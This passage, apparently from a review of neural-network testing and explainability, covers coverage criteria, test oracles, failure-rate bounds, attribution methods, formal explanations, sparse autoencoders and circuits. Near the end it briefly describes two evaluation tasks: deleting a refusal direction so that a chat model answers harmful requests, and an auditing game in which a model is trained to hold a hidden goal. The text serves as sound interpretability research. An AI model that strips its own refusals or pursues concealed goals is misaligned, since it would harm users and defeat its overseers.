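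Fuzzing uses random changes instead of gradients. A fuzzer alters existing inputs, runs the network on them and keeps the ones that produce new behaviour to alter again. TensorFuzz identifies new behaviour by comparing an input with its nearest neighbours among earlier ones. It has found numerical errors and disagreements between networks and their compressed versions. DeepHunter uses DeepGauge's criteria and nine image transformations, including rotation, blurring and contrast changes.

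Random changes may never reach a particular objective. Concolic ("concrete" plus "symbolic") testing therefore alternates between running the network and solving equations. Suppose the only test so far is (0.4, 0.5). The concrete run gives h2 a weighted sum of −0.1, so that neuron is off. In a larger network, the tool would choose the uncovered neuron closest to switching on, for example one with a sum of −1 rather than −100.

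The symbolic step then looks for the nearest input with x1 − x2 above 0. For a neuron in a later layer, the tool also requires every earlier neuron to stay on or off as before, so that the problem stays linear and a linear-programming solver can handle it. In this example, the solution is just past (0.45, 0.45), such as (0.46, 0.44). Both neurons are now on, coverage is complete, and the network's answer is correct.

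Huang reports that the concolic tool DeepConcolic covered 97% to 98% of neurons on handwritten digits, compared with 81% to 83% for DeepXplore. On CIFAR-10, DeepConcolic covered 90% or nearly 100%, depending on the distance measure, compared with 78% to 90% for DeepXplore. These figures don't measure how many errors the tools found or how important those errors were. *RobOT* (2021) notes that gradient attacks such as PGD can also generate tests.

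### Is a suite with higher coverage better?

The argument for coverage comes from ordinary software testing. Some faults appear only when a particular part of a program runs, so tests that exercise more parts should find more faults, and fixing those faults should improve the program. This argument applies to neural networks only if different neurons correspond to different behaviour. Pei and colleagues offer some evidence that they do. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 46.

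But that result concerns inputs of different classes, whereas an input that triggers a fault often looks much like one that doesn't. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) notes that coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour into small regions, and reports that adversarial examples are spread throughout these regions while natural test images are very sparse there. The paper suggests that earlier tools found faults mainly because they searched for adversarial inputs, rather than because they achieved high coverage. The experiments were preliminary, but larger studies have since tested the same idea.

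Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with three methods and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, which gave 100 networks including the originals. They compared eight coverage criteria with two kinds of robustness measure using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the networks identically and −1 when the rankings are opposite.

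Neuron coverage correlated negatively with the robustness estimate CLEVER, with coefficients between −0.16 and −0.29. The one positive correlation between coverage and robustness was weak and appeared on CIFAR-10. Every network for a dataset received the same test images, so differences in coverage came from the networks, and these correlations don't show whether a test suite with higher coverage is better for a given network. The retraining results are more relevant to that question, and there the increases in coverage from the added attack images had no positive correlation with gains in robustness.

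Harel-Canada and colleagues varied the tests by adding a term to two standard attacks that favoured more even activity across neurons, which usually raised coverage. They then generated 2,095 suites of 100 images and compared coverage with the share of attacks that succeeded. Only 2 of 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and to favour certain output classes.

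Part of the negative result may come from the method. An attack that also has to spread out a network's activity has less freedom to cause an error, and the average success rate fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% when that term had its largest weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their finding as a lack of correlation and don't claim that neuron coverage is useless, but their evidence counts strongly against using it as the goal of test generation.

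The most direct test is to retrain a network and examine the result. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-driven tests with gradient attacks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with a larger network and higher-resolution satellite images. Yang and colleagues used DeepHunter to generate images that a network misclassified, divided them by whether they increased coverage, and retrained networks on each group.

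Networks retrained on images that increased coverage were not significantly better on any of eleven measures (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). The experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but it gives testers little reason to favour those images. Gradient attacks also caused more misclassifications than DeepHunter did (p < 0.001).

Yang and colleagues' results still support using several test generators. Retraining against gradient attacks did not fix the failures that DeepHunter found, and vice versa. This remained true when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to changes in pixel values, although Yan and colleagues had attributed the problem to changes such as rotation, which gradient attacks can't make. A tool can therefore find useful tests even if the coverage measure that guides it has little value.

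### Can a better measure rescue coverage?

Some researchers reply to the critics that coverage is a sound idea but neuron coverage is a crude version of it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) proposes eight requirements for a good coverage criterion and a new criterion, NLC, that meets them all. NLC needs no threshold. It measures how widely each neuron's outputs vary across the tests and how the outputs of neurons in the same layer vary together. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) instead uses explanations to focus coverage on the neurons that matter most.

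Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC lacks more basic properties. If two tests make a neuron output 10 and −10, for example, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the original tests are still included. Yuan and colleagues avoid such drops by ignoring tests that don't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first, and 100 if 10 and −10 do.

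In Kim and colleagues' experiments on real networks, the order changed NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so it can't show that a suite is complete. Kim and colleagues also object that the original evaluation assumed a more diverse suite must have higher coverage, which is much of what it should have shown. They still think NLC could help a tool choose its next test, and it seems right to use a score to explore a network but not to decide when to stop testing it.

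A more modest defence of neuron coverage is that it shows what the tests have not exercised. When a ReLU neuron outputs 0 on every test, its outgoing weights have had no effect on any result. If the reference input is the only test, for example, changing the weight between h2 and the output from −1 to −1,000 would not change the answer. Low coverage at a threshold of 0 therefore justifies more testing, but high coverage is a poor reason to stop. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that the same is true of code coverage in ordinary software.

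Mutation testing measures the sensitivity of a test suite by changing the network. A tester deletes neurons, alters weights or swaps activation functions, then counts how many of the changed networks, called mutants, the tests catch. Such a change usually introduces a bug in a program, but in a network it may remove one. For example, deleting h2 from the small network makes it answer A everywhere, which is right throughout the ball of radius 0.55. This mutant is better than the original within the ball, so no test there with a correct oracle would catch it.

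### Finding the right answer

Test inputs are easy to generate in large numbers, but the network's answers are often hard to check. The most direct oracle is a person who labels each input, which is expensive and sometimes difficult even for experts. Pei and colleagues note that a security specialist may have to run a suspicious program to find out whether it is malware. For language models, a single correct label may not exist, because many different answers can be acceptable.

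Comparing networks requires no labels but provides less information. The small network and its repaired version, which adds a bias of 0.1 to the first neuron, disagree at (0.6, −0.05). The original outputs B and the repaired version outputs A, so one of them must be wrong. They also disagree at (2, −0.03), but the oracle gives no answer there, and the disagreement doesn't show which network to fix. With three or more networks, Pei and colleagues use the majority output as the label. Retraining digit classifiers on 100 images labelled this way improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than retraining on random or adversarial images.

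DeepXplore can't find an error that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues consider such errors unlikely when different teams build and train the networks, but adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another. DeepXplore can also miss differences between networks that are too similar. When Pei and colleagues compared two classifiers whose training sets differed by a single image, it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

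A metamorphic relation specifies how a network's outputs on related inputs should compare, without specifying the outputs themselves. For example, a driving network should choose about the same steering angle for images of the same road in sun and in rain. DeepTest checks such relations on transformed road images, and DeepRoad uses a generative network to change the weather in the images. Local robustness is also a metamorphic relation.

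A network can pass such a test and still give the wrong answer. Suppose doubling both inputs of the small network should never change the class. The network always satisfies this relation, since it has no biases and doubling the inputs doubles f. It gives B at both (0.6, −0.05) and (1.2, −0.1), so the test passes even though the first answer is wrong. The relation can also be wrong. Heavy rain may justify braking, and an artificial rainstorm may hide lane markings a driver would need. Someone who knows the task has to decide which changes should not affect the answer.

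### What a run of successes can prove

Statistical testing gives a direct estimate of how often a network fails. Suppose it fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution. The probability that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

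The 3 in the bound 3/n is approximately the natural logarithm of 20, so a network with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. If the network fails one test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Inputs that the small network gets wrong fill about 4.4% of its ball of radius 0.55. If tests are drawn uniformly from the ball, 20 tests miss all of these inputs with probability 0.956^20, or about 0.4. A tester needs about 66 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one. After the single successful test (0.6, 0.4), neuron coverage is already 100%, but the statistical upper bound on the failure rate is still 95%.

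Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 successful tests, which is usually practical. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million, and below one in a billion about three billion. A person checking one answer every ten seconds without a break would need about 950 years to check three billion. An automatic oracle could be much faster, but its own error rate would have to be far below one in a billion. Passing tests alone can't provide enough evidence for systems where failures must be extremely rare.

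The bound also requires the test inputs to come from the distribution the network meets in use. If x2 is always above 0.2 in practice, the small network never fails inside the ball. If most inputs lie close to (0.6, −0.03), it fails on nearly all of them. A tester who samples evenly from the ball would report 4.4% in both cases. Consecutive video frames violate the independence requirement, so a thousand frames of one empty road contain much less information than a thousand separate scenes. The average failure rate is almost irrelevant when an attacker chooses the worst input.

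For the same reason, the share of errors among generated tests doesn't estimate the failure rate. DeepXplore obtained a disagreement from almost every starting image on some networks because it searched for one. Test selection has a similar bias. Testers may find more errors for the same labelling effort by choosing the images on which a network is least certain, or those with the most surprising neuron values. But they also need a random sample to estimate how often errors occur. If they then retrain the network to fix the errors they found, the bound from the old tests no longer applies, and they need a fresh random sample for the new network.

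## Explaining a single decision

An explanation of a single decision is usually an attribution, which scores each input feature, such as a pixel or a loan applicant's income, by how much it contributed to the decision. People want explanations for different purposes, and an explanation that serves one purpose well can be useless for another.

Suppose someone tells a user that the small network classified (0.6, 0.4) as A because both inputs are well above zero. This may satisfy the user, but it isn't faithful to the network, because when x2 is 0.4 the class is A whatever x1 is. An engineer who wants to repair the error at (0.6, −0.05) needs more than the explanation "the class is B because x2 is negative". That explanation is faithful, but it doesn't identify the bias of the first neuron, which the earlier repair changed.

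Huang and colleagues consider an explanation valid if users rank it highly. But the tests described below suggest that people often can't recognise false explanations, so high rankings may be a poor proxy for faithfulness.

### Four ways to score features

**Gradient saliency** scores each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input, as the first saliency maps did. For the small network, the gradient is (0, 2) at (0.6, 0.4), where both hidden neurons are on, and (1, 1) at (0.4, 0.6), where the second is off. The gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the input.

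**Integrated gradients** starts from a baseline input b, such as a black picture, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The score of feature j is its total change multiplied by its average slope along the way:

(x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), where b is the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores at (0.4, 0.6) are (0.4, 0.6). With a baseline of (1, 0), where f is also 0, they are (−0.1, 1.1). The choice of baseline therefore determines whether x1 counts for or against class A.

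**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) runs the network on random inputs around x and fits a linear formula to the outputs. The formula's coefficients are the scores. At (0.6, 0.4), a large sample with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 in each input gives about (0.31, 1.66). The score for x1 is positive because some samples have x1 less than x2, where x1 does affect the output. With much less noise, the scores approach the gradient.

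**SHAP** borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the average output when the features in S keep their values and the others come from reference data. With d features, the score of feature j is

sum over all S without j of [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d! ] · [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

This is the average change in v when j joins, over all the orders in which features could join. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

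For the small network, suppose the reference data is spread evenly over the unit square. At (0.6, 0.4), v is 0.833 with no features known, 0.92 with x1 known, 0.72 with x2 known and 0.8 with both. The score for x1 is the average of 0.92 − 0.833 and 0.8 − 0.72, or 0.08. The score for x2 is the average of 0.72 − 0.833 and 0.8 − 0.92, or −0.12.

| Method | Scores for (x1, x2) at (0.6, 0.4) | At (0.4, 0.6) |
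|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| LIME, noise variance 0.1 | (0.31, 1.66) | (0.66, 1.31) |
| SHAP, even reference data | (0.08, −0.12) | (−0.02, 0.18) |

At (0.6, 0.4), SHAP gives x2 a negative score, although raising x2 would raise f. Both results are correct because the gradient compares the input with its immediate neighbours, while SHAP compares it with typical inputs, and 0.4 is below the average x2 of 0.5. But a user who sees only the scores could easily misread the SHAP score of −0.12 as advice to lower x2.

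### Does the map depend on the network?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether popular saliency methods respond to what a network has learned. In one check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. This network matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of its training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a map hardly changes in these checks, it can't explain what the original network learned.

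Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient with respect to a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and uses no trained network. People may well rank the outline of a bird highly as an explanation of "bird", so under Huang and colleagues' definition an edge detector could produce valid explanations.

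With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original map. The bird remained visible partly because the method multiplies each slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is black, every black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background always stays visible.

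Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement, since a gradient with all its signs reversed would pass too. Failing them may also count less against a method than it seems to, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data. In its modified tests, each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation then passed, as the plain gradient did. These pictures make a better test because the experimenter knows which object the map should highlight. Researchers still use the original randomisation check; *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new type of image classifier.

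### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on all attribution methods that have two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

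SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the features are continuous, that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to a feature near x, such as that the output rises or that it falls. Under these assumptions, no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. For any such rule, the worst-case chances of recognising a rise and of recognising a fall add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

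The reason is easy to see with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Consider these two functions:

max(0, x)

3·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5)

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 for both. But raising x slightly above 1 increases max(0, x) and decreases the other function. If x were something a loan applicant could change, the applicant could not tell from the score whether to raise or lower it. The general proof works similarly, by adjusting the model far from x until the scores are as required.

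This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the three image datasets. The image test was perhaps a little harsh because it used single pixels, whereas people usually read a saliency map by region.

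Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs to find out. For example, an engineer might suspect that a classifier relies on a ten-pixel watermark. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change to those pixels can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this wouldn't work for a whole picture.

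Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extended the negative results to more methods, for tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone doesn't. If a model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is uninformative, because the slope may change completely a tiny distance away. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Collecting any finite number of these explanations doesn't help. But gradients become informative once the user knows a limit on how large they are and how fast they can change, and SHAP does once the user knows a limit on the depth of the tree.

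### What defenders can say

Despite these theorems, Günther and colleagues accept attributions as a heuristic for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. If an attribution highlights a watermark, an engineer can cover the watermark and run the network again. A patient or a loan applicant usually has no way to check such an explanation, so the theorems matter much more when someone gives them an attribution as the reason for a decision.

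Some criticism also treats an explanation of the model as if it were a claim about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the correct answer. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus noise, and another measures only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The noise sensor reveals nothing about the signal by itself, but the model uses it, so a faithful explanation should give it a score. That score would mislead only someone who took it to mean that the noise reading is itself associated with the signal.

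Explanations can change when a network is retrained. *Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps for heart-trace classifiers that differed only in the random seed used in training. The classifiers all performed well, but the average correlation between their maps was only 0.52. The attribution methods may still be sound, since equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of a trace. But the low correlation is a good reason not to use one network's map to discover which parts of a heartbeat matter medically.

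Correlated features make this worse. If two features are nearly interchangeable, two equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concludes that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete all at once. It also finds that a version of SHAP designed for correlated features doesn't help when both features have the same effect. Scoring groups of features together is more promising, and *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a positive result for this approach.

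Evaluations now tend to combine several partial tests, including randomisation, tasks with a known answer and checks for agreement between retrained models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a reporting checklist. It organises the methods by choices such as the baseline, the path from it, the neighbourhood sampled and what it means for a feature to be absent. As the small network shows, readers need to know these choices to interpret even the sign of a score.

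### Formal explanations

A formal explanation is a set of features that guarantees the decision, rather than a set of scores. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines it by two conditions. Every input that agrees with the input x on the features in the set must get the same class as x, and removing any feature from the set must break this guarantee.

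For the small network, the set {x2} is a formal explanation at both (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), even though the gradients at the two points were quite different. Fixing x2 at 0.4 or 0.6 guarantees class A for every x1. Fixing x1 alone is not enough, because the class becomes B at (0.6, −0.05) and (0.4, −0.05).

This kind of explanation avoids the negative results above. Günther and colleagues show that a rule that holds for every input it covers stays informative however complex the model is. This is no longer true for trees of unlimited depth if the rule has even a few exceptions.

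A verifier can compute a formal explanation by freeing features one at a time. In practice, it usually lets them vary only within ε of their original values. For the small network at (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.55, the procedure is:

1. Fix both inputs.
2. Free x1, so that it runs from 0.05 to 1.15. The verifier proves that the class is always A, so x1 stays free.
3. Free x2 as well, so that it runs from −0.15 to 0.95. The verifier finds a counterexample, such as (0.6, −0.05), so x2 goes back to 0.4 and stays there.
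4. No features are left to try, and the explanation is {x2}.

One pass over the features is enough. If freeing a feature lets the class change, it will still do so once more features are free, so there is no need to check that feature again. The order of the features can affect the result when fixing either of two would be enough to guarantee the answer.

### Size and running time

This procedure needs up to one verifier call per feature, and each call can be slow. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, which speeds up the procedure by testing features in batches, reusing case splits from earlier calls and starting each new search for a counterexample from the last near miss. For a network with 20 hidden neurons, FaVeX reduced the average time per handwritten digit from 183 seconds to 21.

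On larger networks the verifier often runs out of time. The standard method then keeps the feature fixed, although it may not matter. De Palma and colleagues instead mark it as "unknown" and let it vary in later calls, which makes counterexamples much easier to find. These are their results for handwritten digits of 784 pixels. The two smaller networks use the standard method:

| Hidden neurons | ε | Pixels in the explanation | Of these, unknown | Average time |
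|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | None reported | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | None reported | 48 seconds |
| Up to 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 94 | 10 minutes |
| Up to 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 249 | 74 minutes |

The numbers for the largest network are averages over only three images. With the standard method, explaining each digit took about four hours on the same network, and the verifier found no counterexamples, so those explanations may not be as small as possible.

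An explanation with 457 of 784 pixels is faithful, but a person learns very little from it. The 207 pixels with known counterexamples are more useful. In one example, they form a pattern that suggests how to turn the digit into a different one.

One way to save work is to consider only one wrong class. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, point out that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is much more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. Their tool, ViTaX, ranks features by how strongly they affect the choice between the correct class and one dangerous alternative. It then finds how many of the top-ranked features can vary by ε together without the network switching to that alternative. If a group is safe, so is every smaller group from the top of the ranking, so ViTaX can use binary search,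 which takes about ten verifier calls for 784 features.

ViTaX returns the features that may change, whereas a formal explanation contains those that have to stay fixed. At (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.3, ViTaX would return both inputs of the small network, because the class stays A however they vary within that distance. This is useful evidence about a particular danger, but it does little to explain why the network chose A.

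### The case against Shapley values

Marques-Silva and his co-authors use formal explanations to argue that SHAP scores can be badly misleading. One of their examples has two features that are each 0 or 1:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1) the output is 1, and fixing x1 at 1 guarantees this whatever x2 is. If all four inputs are equally likely, v is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with x1 known, 1.25 with x2 known and 1 with both known. The score for x1 is the average of 0.25 and −0.25, which is 0, even though x1 alone is enough to determine the output here. All the credit, 0.25, goes to x2, even though changing x2 while x1 stays at 1 would not affect the output.

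*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for true-or-false functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues also give an example with a continuous function.

SHAP scores can be defended as correct measures of how learning a feature's value changes the expected output. Learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected output if x1 is still unknown. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but not of the common practice of reading a score of zero as "this feature didn't matter".

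Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but setting v to 1 if the known features guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. In the example, x1 then scores 1 and x2 scores 0. They compared the top five features under the old and new scores on 11 datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same ranking). They report "essentially no correlation", but this is an overstatement, because the average was 0 for handwritten digits and 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. For complex models, their tool checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, so it doesn't prove that the guarantee holds for the rest.

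### Guarantees over unrealistic inputs

Formal explanations can also be larger than necessary because they cover inputs that never occur. The verifier lets pixels vary independently, so its checks include images with random speckles that no camera would produce. A pixel may be in the explanation only because one of those images changes the class. If x2 never falls below 0.2 in practice, the small network outputs A for every input that occurs, so the smallest sufficient set of features is empty. The explanation {x2} is still correct, but x2 is needed only for inputs that don't occur. SHAP often has a similar problem because it combines features from different inputs and may create, say, an applicant with a high income and no job.

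Limiting the guarantee to recorded data excludes unrealistic inputs, but it also leaves out realistic inputs that nobody has recorded. It would be better to have the verifier consider only realistic inputs, recorded or not, but someone would have to specify which inputs are realistic. For images, this is the same specification problem that limits verification.

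## Explaining how the whole network works

An explanation of one decision doesn't show what the network will do with a different input. To explain the network as a whole, researchers either build a simpler model that gives the same answers or try to describe the computation inside the network.

### Simpler stand-ins

The small network has an exact stand-in, a decision tree with two questions:

1. Is x2 at least 0? If yes, the class is A.
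2. If no, is x1 greater than x2? If yes, the class is B, and otherwise it is A.

Dropping the second question leaves a simpler rule, "A if x2 is at least 0, otherwise B". It agrees with the network on 99.9% of the ball of radius 0.55, but only 87.5% of the square in which both inputs run from −1 to 1. The accuracy of a stand-in therefore means little unless its developers say which inputs they measured it on.

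Even the exact tree doesn't show how the network computes its answers. No part of the tree corresponds to h1 or h2, so we can't use it to predict that deleting h2 would make the network output class A for every input.

Huang and colleagues describe several ways to build stand-ins for a network. One looks for a rule that covers a given input and for which the network almost always gives the same class to the inputs covered. Another extracts decision rules from each layer and combines them into a tree. A third gives a separate linear formula for each pattern of active and inactive units in a ReLU network. This is exact, but a real network has far too many patterns to list.

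The fourth method applies to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. It produces an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. The algorithm builds a candidate automaton and compares it with a second one derived from the network's internal values. If the two give different results for a sequence, the algorithm determines which one to correct, then compares them again. According to the survey's comparison, only the tree and the automaton explain the network over its whole input space.

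### An information theory of training

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tried to explain networks by how they learn. They tracked two quantities for each hidden layer T during training: I(X;T), how much the layer's values reveal about the input X, and I(T;Y), how much they reveal about the correct answer Y. Both rose at first. Later I(X;T) fell while I(T;Y) kept rising, as if the network were discarding irrelevant detail. They argued that networks work on new inputs because of this compression.

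Several teams objected in 2018 that I(X;T) can't behave like this in an ordinary network, because the input fully determines the layer's values. If there are 1,024 equally likely inputs and each produces different values, I(X;T) is exactly 10 bits, whatever the weights are. For continuous inputs it is infinite. The published curves showed an estimate of I(X;T) that sorted each neuron's values into bins. If training pushes the values closer together, more of them share a bin and the estimate falls, even though the exact values still identify the input.

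Some critics proposed adding noise to the hidden layers, which makes I(X;T) meaningful. But the theory then describes a noisy network rather than the one people use. Huang and colleagues still called this an active area in 2020, but the later work described below takes a different approach.

### Features as directions

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to describe the computation a network performs. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of an online review of safety research, summarises the method as splitting a model into interacting components, describing what each computes, and checking their causal effects.

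It isn't obvious what the components should be. When both hidden neurons of the small network are on,

h1 + h2 = 2·x1

h1 − h2 = 2·x2

The network represents each input as a direction in the space of hidden values, (1, 1) for x1 and (1, −1) for x2, and no single neuron represents either input. Researchers call a property that a network represents this way a feature. This fits the early finding by Szegedy and colleagues that random mixtures of neurons looked as meaningful as single neurons.

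According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons by using directions that aren't quite perpendicular. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, but three features could share them along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds up the results.

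If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two false ones. If the first two features are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. It would also explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things. The best-known such neuron, in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

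### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate such features. It takes the values h of a layer and computes a longer list a, with one number per feature, from which it reconstructs h:

a = max(0, W·h + b)

ĥ = D·a + c

Training chooses the matrices W and D and the constants b and c to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ·(a1 + a2 + … + am)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second keeps most features at zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature and has a fixed length of 1. Without this limit, training could reduce the second term by shrinking a and enlarging D.

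The penalty makes the reconstruction less accurate. In the example with three features, suppose h is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2. The minimum is at a = (0.9, 0, 0), so the autoencoder activates only the right feature but reconstructs h as (0.9, 0). A larger λ would increase the error.

Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each feature and try to name it. This can be a lot of work when the network is a language model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature values, many of them about syntax or particular words. Averaging the activity over each turn of the conversation before training the autoencoder reduces this number. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74% accuracy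 against 95%.

### A circuit with 26 parts

A circuit is a group of components that together produce some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced one in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, which move information between words. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", this circuit leads the model to add "Mary".

The circuit contains 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others stop later heads from attending to the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

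To test this account, the researchers replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences. The full model scored the right name 3.56 points higher than the wrong one on average, and the circuit alone kept 87% of that difference. When they switched off the name movers, the difference fell by only 5%, far less than this account predicted, because other heads took over their role.

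The 87% figure covers one type of sentence in a small model, so it is weak evidence of how much of the model's overall behaviour anyone can explain. The backup heads also show that removing an important part may have little visible effect.

### How to tell whether an explanation is right

A good explanation should predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed, predict what happens when someone changes the network's internals, and be more useful than a simpler method. The exact tree for the small network predicts unobserved behaviour perfectly, but it doesn't predict the effects of changing the network's internals.

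In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued for judging all interpretability work by tasks with measurable results. One such task is to delete the single direction that is claimed to control whether a chat model refuses a request, then check whether the model answers harmful requests. Another is a game in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and a second team has to find it.

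Interventions often succeed only partly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied a couplet in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit". Their tool's output suggested that the model had already chosen "rabbit" by the end of the first line. They changed the model's internal values at that point towards a plan to end with "mouse", and this worked about half the time. This is good evidence that the plan affects the output, but their account is incomplete. They suggest that the plan may be spread over several words or matter more in another layer.

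Simple baselines have been especially hard for sparse autoencoders to beat. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, mainly trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. In hindsight, the team thought it had learned little from these two measures about whether the autoencoders were useful.

A Google DeepMind team tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It expected a classifier built from a few of their readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Results were also poor for unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. Google DeepMind therefore gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still considers them powerful for finding things nobody was looking for. For example, researchers used them to discover that language models have internal signals for whether they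 can recall facts about a person or thing. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends collecting examples of it instead.

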